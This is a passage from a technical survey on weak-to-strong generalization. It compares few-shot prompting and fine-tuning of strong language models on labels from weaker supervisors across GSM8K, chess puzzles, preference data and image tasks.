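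The researchers also describe an idealised procedure without this error. It estimates the student's and the supervisor's concepts separately, matches them, and then combines the supervisor's choice of concept with the student's way of carrying it out. In a small test, they sampled answers from a student that mixed two personas, grouped the answers by similarity, and fine-tuned the student on the group closest to the weak answers. The student learned the persona fully and stayed accurate. Refinement also kept it accurate but only partly transferred the persona, and weak training lowered accuracy. The researchers doubt that the procedure is practical for tasks like mathematics, where nobody can sort answers into a few clear concepts.

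In the same comparison on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical ability from weak solutions. Training on refined solutions improved it, but it still did worse than a version trained on GPT-4o's solutions. That gap may overstate the error in the refined solutions, because GPT-4o is also better at mathematics than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Four weak solutions in a prompt, or thousands in training

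Refinement ends in training, so it tests the prompt only indirectly. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) tested the prompt directly in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*. Their student was Llama 2 70B, and one of its supervisors was Gemma 2B, which solved 25% of GSM8K problems after fine-tuning on correct solutions. They prompted the student with four of Gemma's solutions, chosen at random. In the naive training arm, they trained it on Gemma's solutions to all 7,000 training problems.

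The researchers then built a better training set from both sources. The student solved the training problems with weak examples in its prompt, and they kept only the problems on which it reached the same final answer as the supervisor. About 88% of the answers they kept were correct. Finally, they trained the student to prefer the solutions it was confident in over solutions with other answers.

A repeat of the experiment used newer models on OlympicArena, a set of very hard questions. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B supervised the base Llama 3 70B.

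| Method | GSM8K | OlympicArena |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 25.2% | 11.8% |
| Student trained on all weak solutions | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Student prompted with four weak solutions | 56.5% | 8.6% |
| Student prompted with four selected weak solutions | 64.1% | |
| Student trained on agreed solutions (best version) | 60.1% | 13.1% |
| Student after preference training (best version) | 64.5% | 15.7% |

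If Gemma is as accurate on the training problems as on the test, about three of the four solutions in a typical prompt are wrong. The student still solved more than half of the test problems when prompted this way, but training on the same supervisor's errors limited it to 29%.

The table also makes the new training method look less impressive. Yang and colleagues report that it beats naive training by 31 points on GSM8K, but the four-example prompt alone provides 27 of those points. Even the full procedure, with preference training, is only half a point ahead of a prompt with better examples. That prompt is not a fair baseline, though, because the paper doesn't explain how someone without correct answers would find the better examples. The weak solutions did help as prompt examples here, since the student scored much higher with them than zero-shot.

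The ranking reverses on OlympicArena. Prompted with weak solutions, the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than its 8-billion-parameter supervisor. The gap between prompting and naive training is only 12 of 313 questions, so it could partly be chance. A possible explanation is that the supervisor had been trained to follow instructions and the student hadn't, so the weak solutions contained a way of working that the student couldn't learn from four examples.

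*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trains a strong student on the full reasoning of a weaker model that has learned to reason at length. One version keeps solutions with wrong answers in the training data. The premise is that the student can learn the form of the reasoning despite its errors.

In preliminary tests on GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH, Llama 3 70B got most of its performance from prompting, and fine-tuning helped little or made it worse. Yang and colleagues attributed this to unstable training. They moved to OlympicArena because training could no longer add much on the older datasets.

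### When a prompt passes the errors on

Wrong labels in a prompt do the most harm when they share a pattern. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested the extreme case, in which every example has the same label. The task was to decide whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" fits a dog or a cat. Each prompt had eight examples, all labelled "cat", and the test items described dogs.

| Base model | All eight labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
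|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 86% |

A score of 0% means that the model always answered "cat". It would therefore get every cat right, and its accuracy on a balanced test would be about 50%. These prompts are still much worse than prompts without examples, with which the models Liu tested scored 90% or more. A single exception among the examples makes a large difference, as Qwen3 8B scored 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog".

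A small weak-label prompt can have this problem by chance. With five random examples from a supervisor that answers "true" half the time, all five labels agree in about 6% of prompts. If the supervisor answers "true" 80% of the time, they agree in about 33%. A researcher can avoid this without knowing the correct labels by including both examples the supervisor labeled "true" and examples it labeled "false".

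A smaller imbalance in the example labels has a smaller effect. *BiasICL* (2025) varied the share of positive labels among the example medical images in a prompt, and the share of positive predictions rose almost in proportion. If a supervisor reports a disease too often, a model prompted with its labels would therefore do the same to some extent.

Liu's experiments also suggest that the error enters in the upper layers of Llama 3.2 1B, which replace the correct answer with the label from the prompt. The correct answer can be read from the middle of the model's 16 layers almost every time, even when all the labels are "cat". The model still has the knowledge, and a different prompt can bring it out. Fine-tuning on wrong labels instead changes the weights, which affects every later prompt.

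When the labels were a mix of five nonsense words, models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu regards this as evidence against the kind of theory that Somerstep and colleagues use, arguing that a model that infers concepts from evidence should have ignored such labels. But such a model might also infer that the task calls for one of those five words, so the result doesn't rule out that kind of theory.

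Wei and colleagues found that larger models follow reversed labels more readily. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same pattern as the share of reversed labels grows, with or without instruction training. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, sensitivity to label errors also generally grew with model size, but it levelled off at about 6 billion parameters. If the supervisor's errors follow a rule, a large student might learn that rule from a long prompt, much as it would in training, but it has little chance of learning it from a prompt with four or five weak labels.

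A model can also reject correct labels. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) showed o4-mini, an OpenAI model, pictures of animals with captions marked as verified, one of which described an animal as having five legs. The model rejected this caption as wrong, then counted four legs on a cat that had five. This is a single example, but it illustrates how a student model's reliance on its own knowledge, which protects it from a supervisor's mistakes, can also stop it from learning where the supervisor is right.

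Some researchers try to handle label errors within the prompt. Kang and Song (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, adapted methods for training on noisy labels and report that they reduce the harm from wrong labels. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) puts a test item and its label into the prompt and asks the model to copy the label. If the model gives a different label, the method flags the original as possibly wrong. A researcher could use this check on weak labels before prompting or training, but it would also reject correct labels for items that the student itself gets wrong.

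## What fine-tuning on weak labels adds to a prompt

Burns and colleagues got their best results from training, even though a supervisor's errors do more lasting harm there than in a short prompt. Five weak labels in a prompt mainly help the student identify the task. Training on thousands of them can also teach the student where to draw the line between "right" and "wrong" on a particular dataset, because the labels' random errors cancel out. But with that many labels, the student can learn its supervisor's mistakes too.

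### Random errors and the decision threshold

Suppose a supervisor mislabels 30% of questions at random. A student that sees five similar questions and goes with the majority of their labels is right 84% of the time. With 101 similar questions, it is right more than 99.99% of the time. Training a neural network has a similar effect, though the network doesn't count votes. Each wrong label moves the weights a little in the wrong direction, and if the errors are random, these movements largely cancel.

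Burns and colleagues tested this with simple linear classifiers, which they trained on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for each SciQ question. They compared three kinds of weak labels:

- **Random errors.** They flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak classifier. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
- **Errors the student can reproduce.** The supervisor was a classifier that used only some of the features, while the student had all of them and could therefore copy the supervisor exactly. The student hardly improved on it.
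- **Both.** They took a supervisor with 300 features and flipped some of its labels at random. The student ended up about as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips, so training had removed the random errors and kept the rest.

The decision threshold is the score above which a model labels a proposed answer "right". For example, a model might score 100 proposed answers, half of them right, and give every right answer a higher score than every wrong one. If 80 answers score above its threshold, it accepts all 50 right answers but also 30 wrong ones, so its accuracy is only 70%. A higher threshold would fix all 30 errors without any new knowledge about the questions.

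Weak labels can supply this threshold even when many of them are wrong. If the supervisor's errors go equally often in both directions, it still labels about half of the examples "right", and training moves the student towards that share. Five labels are too few to estimate the share well. A random sample of that size is typically off by about 22 percentage points, compared with half a point for 10,000 labels. If the supervisor labels too many examples "right", training would pass on that bias as well.

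A prompted model can also get a better threshold without training, for instance through the calibration on empty inputs that Smith and colleagues used. So if a trained student beats a prompted one only because it has a better threshold, that advantage is easy to remove. Comparing the two models' ROC AUC is a way to check this, because the threshold doesn't affect it. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

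### How students pick up systematic errors

The more weak labels a student is trained on, the more evidence it has about how its supervisor labels. In EleutherAI's Bayesian description, weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the true rule, but pretraining gives the student a strong prior in favour of the true rule.

A toy calculation shows why the number of labels matters. Suppose the prior odds favor the true rule over the supervisor's rule by a million to one, and each label on which the two rules differ doubles the odds of the supervisor's rule. Twenty such labels make the odds about even. If the supervisor is right 75% of the time, a prompt with five labels contains one or two such labels, and a training set of 10,000 contains about 2,500.

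With unlimited data, naive fine-tuning should therefore end in perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues looked for early signs of this in students trained for a single pass over the data to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on correct labels often rose at first, then fell well before the pass was over. Since the student saw each example only once, it must have been learning regularities in the supervisor's errors rather than memorising examples. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

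Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR on this task. On the language datasets, it would have added about 10 points over the researchers' rule, which stops training based on agreement with the weak labels. These estimates are slightly too high because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

The researchers also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a perfect student would agree with it on 70% of questions. After naive fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so students were repeating some of its errors. Larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to fit the labels.

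This resistance seems to come from pretraining. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared versions of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, pretrained on 1 million, 10 million and 100 billion words. They trained each version on weak labels from simple rules, such as keyword matches. The versions with little pretraining fitted the weak labels better than the correct ones throughout training. The fully pretrained version fitted the correct labels better at first, but later drifted towards the weak labels.

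The protection depends on the supervisor's errors being hard for the student to predict. When Burns and colleagues put all the errors on the longest questions, students learned them much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. In a more extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to every question as a remark that the user thinks the answer is correct or incorrect, so the student only had to copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

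The researchers worry that human supervision will be closer to this second test. A model pretrained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes. The results with small models as supervisors may therefore overstate how well training works.

### The confidence loss, step by step

The confidence loss limits imitation by mixing the student's own predictions into the training target. For an input *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the probability the student gives to the label 1, and let *f_w*(*x*) be the supervisor's probability. The loss is

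$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f_t(x))$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification, which is lowest when the student's probability equals the target. The term *f̂ₜ*(*x*) is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold *t*, and α sets how much weight it gets. One training step goes like this:

1. Run the student on a batch of 32 examples and record its probabilities.
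2. Choose *t* so that exactly half of the probabilities lie above it.
3. Round the probabilities above *t* to 1 and the others to 0.
4. For each example, compute the target (1 − α) *f_w*(*x*) + α *f̂ₜ*(*x*). Training towards this single target is equivalent to using the two-part loss.
5. Adjust the weights to move the student's probabilities towards the targets.

The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct, while the student's probability for it stays above the threshold. For one of the largest students, the target changes as follows:

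| Training completed | α | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 20% and later | 0.75 | 0.80 |

At the start, the student trains towards "incorrect", as in naive fine-tuning. By the end of the first fifth of training, it trains towards "correct", against its supervisor's label. Once α exceeds 0.5, no weak label can outweigh the student's rounded prediction. Even if the supervisor gives the answer zero probability of being correct, the target is still 0.75 when α is at its maximum. The weak labels have the most influence in the early steps, when they can establish what the task is. After that, they mostly change the level of confidence the student is trained towards, although they can still push a borderline prediction across the threshold.

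For the largest student with the smallest supervisor, part of the rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% therefore comes from knowledge the student already had, which a prompt can also bring out, rather than from the weak labels. A useful control would apply the same loss to a student whose initial labels come from its own zero-shot predictions. If that student performed as well, the supervisor would be unnecessary.

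Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss works roughly as intended, lowering the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions where the supervisor is wrong. In a few of the best cases, the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the weak labels it was trained on. The loss also reduces overfitting. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping training at the ideal point instead of relying on the weak labels added 15 points to PGR with naive fine-tuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

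A confidence loss helps little, or does harm, when the student and supervisor are similar in size, or when larger models do worse on a dataset even with correct labels. Confidence losses also gave poor results in experiments on data where one label was much more common than the other.

### Replications on open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used the 22 language datasets from the original study, a second copy of one of them and two new ones. On four of these 25 datasets, all the models were nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. On the other 21, the student always beat its supervisor. The scores are ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so the student must have ranked the answers better.

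The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. A fair coin would land heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time, but counting wins ignores the size of the differences. Two tests that account for size gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the confidence loss must have done much worse on some of the other five datasets. EleutherAI calls the evidence weak and notes that the original study found little effect for models of this size. It roughly estimates that Llama 3 8B corresponds to about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's pretraining compute, assuming GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters.

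Another of its experiments tests whether the student's own labels would be better training data than the supervisor's. EleutherAI calls it strong-to-strong training:

1. Train the student on weak labels as usual.
2. Let the trained student relabel its own training set.
3. Train a fresh copy of the student on the new labels.
4. Relabel and train once more.

The student's new labels are not all correct, but they should be more accurate than the weak ones because the student is more accurate than its supervisor. A copy that imitated them perfectly would do no worse than the first student. However, neither round improved results consistently. EleutherAI also tried dropping the 10% of weak labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier trained on the student's internal features, but this did worse than keeping them.

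EleutherAI suggests that plain weak-label training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The experiment has no prompting baseline to test this. If Llama 3 8B did better with a few-shot prompt than the trained student, the explanation would be wrong.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports results for the confidence loss with a larger student, Qwen-14B, on three datasets with two supervisors each. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 4.3 points in four of the six cases and stayed the same in one. In the other, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages), it fell from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the 64.9% of the supervisor, GPT-2. The loss seems to help open models more often than not, but nobody has yet shown as large an improvement on them as in the GPT-4 family.

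### A few correct labels or many weak ones

The comparison so far has assumed that correct labels are unavailable. Often they are available but expensive, and the choice is between a few correct labels and many weak ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one. They used the same two models as EleutherAI, where they both worked, and trained the student first on weak labels and then on correct ones.

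The best way to spend the money depends on the budget:

- With $64 or less, buy only weak labels. Even 640 of them aren't enough to complete the student's training, so each additional one still helps.
- With $256 to $512, buy both. There are enough weak labels to get most of their benefit, and the correct labels then take the student further.
- With $1,024 or more, buy only correct labels, or nearly so.

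Mallen and Belrose call these regimes quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant. They also compared several methods on three multiple-choice datasets. The table gives accuracy for the best mix of labels at each budget:

| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt with weak labels | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Fine-tuning | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
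| Fine-tuning with confidence loss | 59% | 69% | 76% | 82% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning with two examples in each prompt | 63% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning, correct labels for uncertain cases | 60% | 70% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Share of labels that are weak (plain fine-tuning) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |

At $65, all the labels are weak. Prompting reaches 58% accuracy and fine-tuning reaches 70%, because training can use labels that a prompt can't. Putting two weakly labelled examples before each training question raises accuracy by another 5 points. Mallen and Belrose think the examples make the task more salient to the model, so that training needs fewer labels. At $17, the advantage of the combination is only 3 points and could be chance, since repeated runs varied by more than that.

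When the researchers combined prompting with fine-tuning, replacing the weak labels in the prompts with correct ones hardly changed accuracy, but replacing the labels the student trained on changed it substantially. This supports the idea that examples in a prompt mostly identify the task, while training labels determine what the student learns about it.

The prompting baseline may be too low because the prompts used the labels "0" and "1". These don't by themselves show which one means "correct", and in earlier experiments, models depended on familiar label words. Mallen and Belrose still found prompting the best method for the smallest budgets, where there were too few labels to train on. They expect prompting to do worse on tasks further from the pretraining data.

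The confidence loss didn't help here either. One reason may be that memory limits kept the batch size at 8. The loss always rounds half of a batch up to 1, but a random batch of 8 usually doesn't contain exactly four correct answers. Even a student that ranked every answer perfectly would get about 14% of its rounded predictions wrong, compared with 7% in a batch of 32. Mallen and Belrose note that batch size matters for this loss.

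Larger students need fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, 256 correct labels were enough to elicit most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge, while even 1,024 weren't reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten, but it is harder to compare because OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions and may use a different fine-tuning procedure. Still, if a large student needs only a few correct labels, thousands of weak ones are worth collecting only when correct labels are nearly impossible to get.

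Zhu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion before the weak-to-strong experiments. They found that several sophisticated methods for training on weak labels all relied on correct labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without correct labels, the methods did no better than the weak labels themselves. Training directly on about 10 correct labels per class instead matched or beat one of the best weak-label methods on most classification tasks. Finding names in text took more, up to 400 correctly labelled sentences on one dataset, though this was only 0.3% of the weakly labelled data.

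Simply fine-tuning on weak labels and then on correct ones did at least as well as the sophisticated methods. Correct labels helped most when they contradicted the weak ones. When more than 70% of the correct labels agreed with the weak ones, accuracy dropped substantially, presumably because they confirmed the bias the model had learned from the weak labels instead of correcting it. With 50 correct labels per class, the weak labels added less than one point on six of the eight datasets.

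Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2021 prompting result that reached 85.9% accuracy on classifying news by topic with four labelled examples in total. Their weak-label method reached 84.2%, using 20 correct labels to choose its settings in addition to the weak training data. The prompt ran on a different model, so this isn't a clean comparison of methods. The weak labels in these experiments also came from crude rules, whose errors are easy to learn, and the student models were small. A larger student might benefit more from labels produced by another language model.

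With many correct labels, fine-tuning outperforms every method that relies on the student's own knowledge. In their main comparison, Shrivastava and colleagues trained on fewer than 3,000 examples per dataset, and methods without correct labels came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning on correct labels. But GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many correctly labelled examples, and fine-tuning on all of them raised accuracy by about 10 points. The methods without correct labels gained less from the additional inputs, and in most cases nothing. Some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes over the data.

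The collapse happened when the model kept labelling new examples with its updated weights, so its errors could feed back into its training. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented it. Even then, random-label and bootstrapped prompting gave no better training data on the large sets than on the small ones. A student's own labels contain its errors, and adding more of these labels doesn't give it information it lacks. Weak labels come from outside the student, but Shrivastava and colleagues didn't train on any, so their results don't show how much of the 10 points a weak supervisor could provide.

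### Keeping the student's answer where it is likely to know

If weak labels help on some questions and hurt on others, the simplest way to use them selectively is to keep only those the supervisor is confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the most confident 5% to 20% of labels from each class. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were, presumably because the loss of data then offset the benefit of cleaner labels.

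The uncertainty method in Mallen and Belrose's table first trains the student on weak labels, then buys correct labels only for the questions on which the student's probability is closest to 0.5. This gained 2 points at the $257 budget and nothing at the other budgets.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* keeps every question but changes where the label comes from. It trains the student to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer:

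1. Prompt the student with questions from another dataset and compare its answers with the correct ones.
2. Train a classifier on top of the student to predict which questions it gets right.
3. Apply the classifier to the weakly labelled questions. If P(IK) is above 0.8, replace the weak label with the student's own answer.
4. On the remaining questions, keep the weak label but average it slightly with the labels of similar questions.
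5. Train the student on the resulting labels.

The average in step 4 is

$$\ell_{\text{new}}(x) = 0.9\,\ell(x) + 0.1 \sum_j a_j\, \ell(x_j)$$

where ℓ is the existing label and the weights *aⱼ* are larger for questions whose internal representations are closer to that of *x*. If the weak label is 0.6 and the weighted average over similar questions is 0.1, the new label is 0.55. This smooths out random errors before training starts.

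The student was Qwen-14B, and each entry gives PGR:

| Supervisor and dataset | Naive fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 45% |

The selective method wins every time, though sometimes narrowly. On BoolQ with the stronger supervisor, it beats another modified loss (not in the table) by only 0.06 points of accuracy.

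The method also uses correct labels, which the other students don't get. Its P(IK) classifier learns from ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers. To test the effect of this extra data, the researchers trained a student on ARC and the weak labels together, without using P(IK) to select labels. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, this student achieved about three quarters of the selective method's accuracy gain over naive fine-tuning on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA. So on SciQ and BoolQ, most of the gain came from the additional training rather than from the selection.

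It is also unclear what the classifier has learned. The paper lists three questions with a P(IK) above 99%, all paired with correct answers, and three with a P(IK) of about 13%, all paired with plausible-sounding wrong answers, such as "acid snow" for acid rain. Six examples prove little, but they are equally consistent with a classifier that responds to how correct an answer looks and one that responds to what the student knows.

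Someone who needs weak supervision would have to train P(IK) on an easier task with known answers and then apply it to a hard one. After training on ARC, the classifier separated the SciQ questions Qwen-14B gets right from those it gets wrong quite well, with an AUC of 0.89. On GSM8K, whose math problems are much harder for the model, the AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. On such a task, the method would replace weak labels with the student's answers with no reliable indication of which are better.

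## Which tasks favour prompting and which favour training

Prompting caught up with naive fine-tuning for the largest models on average across seven tasks, but that average can hide large differences between tasks. Which method works better depends on whether the model has seen the format before, whether anyone can state what they want the model to do, how hard the questions are, and whether something other than the right answer stands out in the data.

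### Chess puzzles and familiar formats

In the chess puzzles used by Burns and colleagues, the model receives a game as a list of moves in standard notation and has to output the best next move. GPT-4's pretraining data included games in the same notation. The prompt therefore needs no instruction that could be badly worded, because a model that continues the record is already attempting the puzzle.

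The pretraining games don't match the task exactly. They contain the moves people actually played, which weren't always the best ones. But OpenAI included only games with players rated at least 1800 on the Elo scale, so the moves came from fairly good players. (On this scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%.)

Zero-shot accuracy rose with model size and was a strong baseline. Some students trained on the moves of a much weaker supervisor were less accurate than the same model prompted zero-shot. PGR, which was close to 0 for the smallest supervisors, doesn't show this drop.

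The training settings may have contributed. The weak labels did not include the supervisor's confidence, and students made five passes over the data without early stopping. A gentler procedure, like the one used for the language tasks, might have preserved more of what the larger models had learned from human games.

Supervisors closer to the student in size gave much better results, with PGR sometimes above 40%. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose. It also helped to use a chain of models, in which a small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for a still larger one. The largest model was trained in the third round. With this chain, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off.

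### Preferences that nobody has written down

The task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a human labeller preferred uses data with which OpenAI trained reward models for ChatGPT. A reward model scores replies, and its scores then guide the chatbot's training. The model scores each reply separately, and the probability that the labeller preferred the second one is

$$P(\text{second preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_2 - s_1)}}$$

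where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two scores. If the second reply scores one point higher, the probability is 73%.

On the preference data, naive fine-tuning on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. A prompt could do much better, but Burns and colleagues wrote prompts only for the seven language datasets and report no prompting baseline for this task. Anthropic later prompted a model on chat preferences, but its written results don't separate the prompt's performance from that of plain weak-label training.

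A prompt could probably capture some of the labellers' preferences. Most people prefer a reply that answers the question to one that doesn't, and a large model has learned this from its training text. The other preferences, such as how to weigh brevity against thoroughness, depend on the particular labellers and their guidelines, and a model can't infer them from a prompt that only asks for the better reply.

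Some information theory shows how many labels it would take. Suppose the labellers' taste consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and nothing in the pretraining data indicates how they made any of them. There are then 2²⁰, or about a million, possible tastes. One correct label on a pair of replies provides at most one bit of information, enough to rule out half of the possibilities, so identifying the right taste takes at least 20 labels. If 25% of the labels are wrong at random, each label provides at most

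$$1 + 0.25 \log_2 0.25 + 0.75 \log_2 0.75 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

and the minimum rises to 106 labels. Five weak labels in a prompt provide less than one bit, which isn't enough to settle even one of the 20 choices. A zero-shot prompt provides nothing unless its author can state the choices, in which case a few sentences would do. Labels from the student itself don't help either, which is why internal coherence maximization did no better than chance on the invented preference for poems about the sun.

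Training should have the advantage on unstated preferences, because thousands of weak labels can provide the missing information. But the labels can only pass on what the supervisor has learned about the labellers. If the supervisor has learned some of the 20 choices incorrectly, the student has no other information to correct the errors. This may partly explain the low PGR, although Burns and colleagues list the difference between the preference data and the language tasks as an open question.

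An extra training step that uses no preference labels did improve the result. Before the weak-label training, the student learned to predict the text of all the replies, including those the labellers had rejected. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even compared with a ceiling that had the same extra step. Also stopping training at the best point, as judged by correct labels, brought PGR to 30–40%. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the extra step may also have exposed the student to better answers than its supervisor could recognise. The same step could come before a prompt, since it needs only unlabelled replies.

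### Hard questions and easy examples

People who can't answer the hard questions in a task can often answer easier ones correctly. They can therefore also prompt or train the model with correct labels on easy examples and then use it on the hard ones.

Chess puzzles have Elo ratings, which measure difficulty by how often people solve them. Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. These models beat the zero-shot baseline on average across all test puzzles, but did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2000 or higher.

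Training on easy puzzles often helped on puzzles rated up to 1500 or more, well beyond the training range, but hurt on the hardest ones. The labels were all correct, so label errors can't explain the harm. Training seems to have made the models favour the kind of move that solves an easy puzzle. The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty here, because they describe the whole sequence of moves and the model predicts only the first.

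Hase and colleagues obtained more encouraging results on questions in ordinary language. They compared several ways of using correct labels with Llama 2 70B, a base model from 2023. The first comparison uses examples of all difficulties:

| Method | Correct labels | ARC | MMLU (science and mathematics) | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 0 | 85.9% | 48.3% | 62.4% | 4.8% |
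| Few-shot prompt | 8 or 10 | 91.8% | 56.8% | 72.9% | 56.2% |
| Linear classifier on the model's features | 160 | 89.5% | 53.0% | 68.8% | |
| Fine-tuning | 160 | 89.5% | 52.8% | 75.1% | 52.6% |

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no trivia questions that require several facts. On this dataset, the few-shot and fine-tuned models reason before they answer.

Few-shot prompting beat fine-tuning on three of the four datasets while using at most a sixteenth as many labels. The fine-tuning was brief, usually 12 updates to a small set of added weights, so it may not show what training could achieve. With thousands of labels, fine-tuning could well beat prompting.

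Zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K was only 4.8%, but here the model had to write the solution itself. In most experiments on this dataset described so far, the model only had to judge a proposed solution, and guessing scored 50%. The zero-shot prompt used a template with placeholders such as "[step one]", which a base model may not have handled correctly. Adding eight examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 51 points. Tasks with long written answers may therefore need examples in the prompt even when the model is able to do them, and a study that compares weak-label training only with a zero-shot prompt could greatly overstate the benefit of training.

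Hase and colleagues then tested the models only on hard questions and compared easy examples with hard ones. For few-shot prompts, the supervision gap recovered, which is 1 if easy examples help as much as hard ones, was:

| Dataset | How the researchers defined difficulty | Supervision gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 0.97 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
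| StrategyQA | Number of facts to combine | 0.72 | −0.21 to 1.65 |
| GSM8K | Number of steps | 0.79 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

Easy examples reportedly close 70% to 100% of the gap, but the intervals support this firmly only for ARC. On StrategyQA, with just 427 hard questions, the result is compatible with their having no benefit. Easier examples also help less. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

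Easy examples do more than show the format. In a control experiment, the researchers filled the prompt with trivial questions in the same format as MMLU or StrategyQA, and accuracy still depended on which examples the prompt contained. Contrary to expectation, Llama 2 70B gained nothing from hard StrategyQA examples when it answered without reasoning.

One experiment in the study comes close to a comparison with weak labels. It trained linear classifiers on either high-school or college questions and assumed that people make twice as many errors when labelling the college ones. When 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong, training on high-school questions gave better results on college questions than training on college questions did. Cleaner labels for an easier task may therefore be more useful than error-prone labels for a hard one. But these errors didn't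 come from a weak model, and all the other labels in the study were correct, so the study doesn't test prompting against weak-label fine-tuning.

The chess and language results may differ because of the amount of training. Ten examples in a prompt, or 160 in a short training run, can show the model what the task is without changing much else. Tens of thousands of easy puzzles can also teach it habits that suit only easy puzzles. But the tasks also differ, and nobody has varied the number of easy examples on both.

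Burns and colleagues rated each example in their language tasks by the size of the smallest model that could reliably label it, then trained models on examples below a certain difficulty. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, though large models often did well with only easy ones.

On OlympicArena, the student did worse than its supervisor when prompted with four weak solutions. Correct easy examples might also have helped there, but Yang, Ma and Liu didn't test them.

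### Images with and without a text prompt

Some image models accept a kind of prompt. CLIP consists of two neural networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. Pretraining on captioned images teaches the networks to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Zero-shot classification then works like this:

1. Write a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a cat".
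2. Turn each text into a vector.
3. Turn the image into a vector.
4. Choose the category whose text vector is most similar to the image vector.

*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP on labels from smaller image models, using DomainNet, a dataset with 345 object categories in six visual styles. Its method, class prototype learning, starts with the text vectors from step 2 and adjusts them until the classifier's probabilities are close to the supervisor's. Both networks stay fixed.

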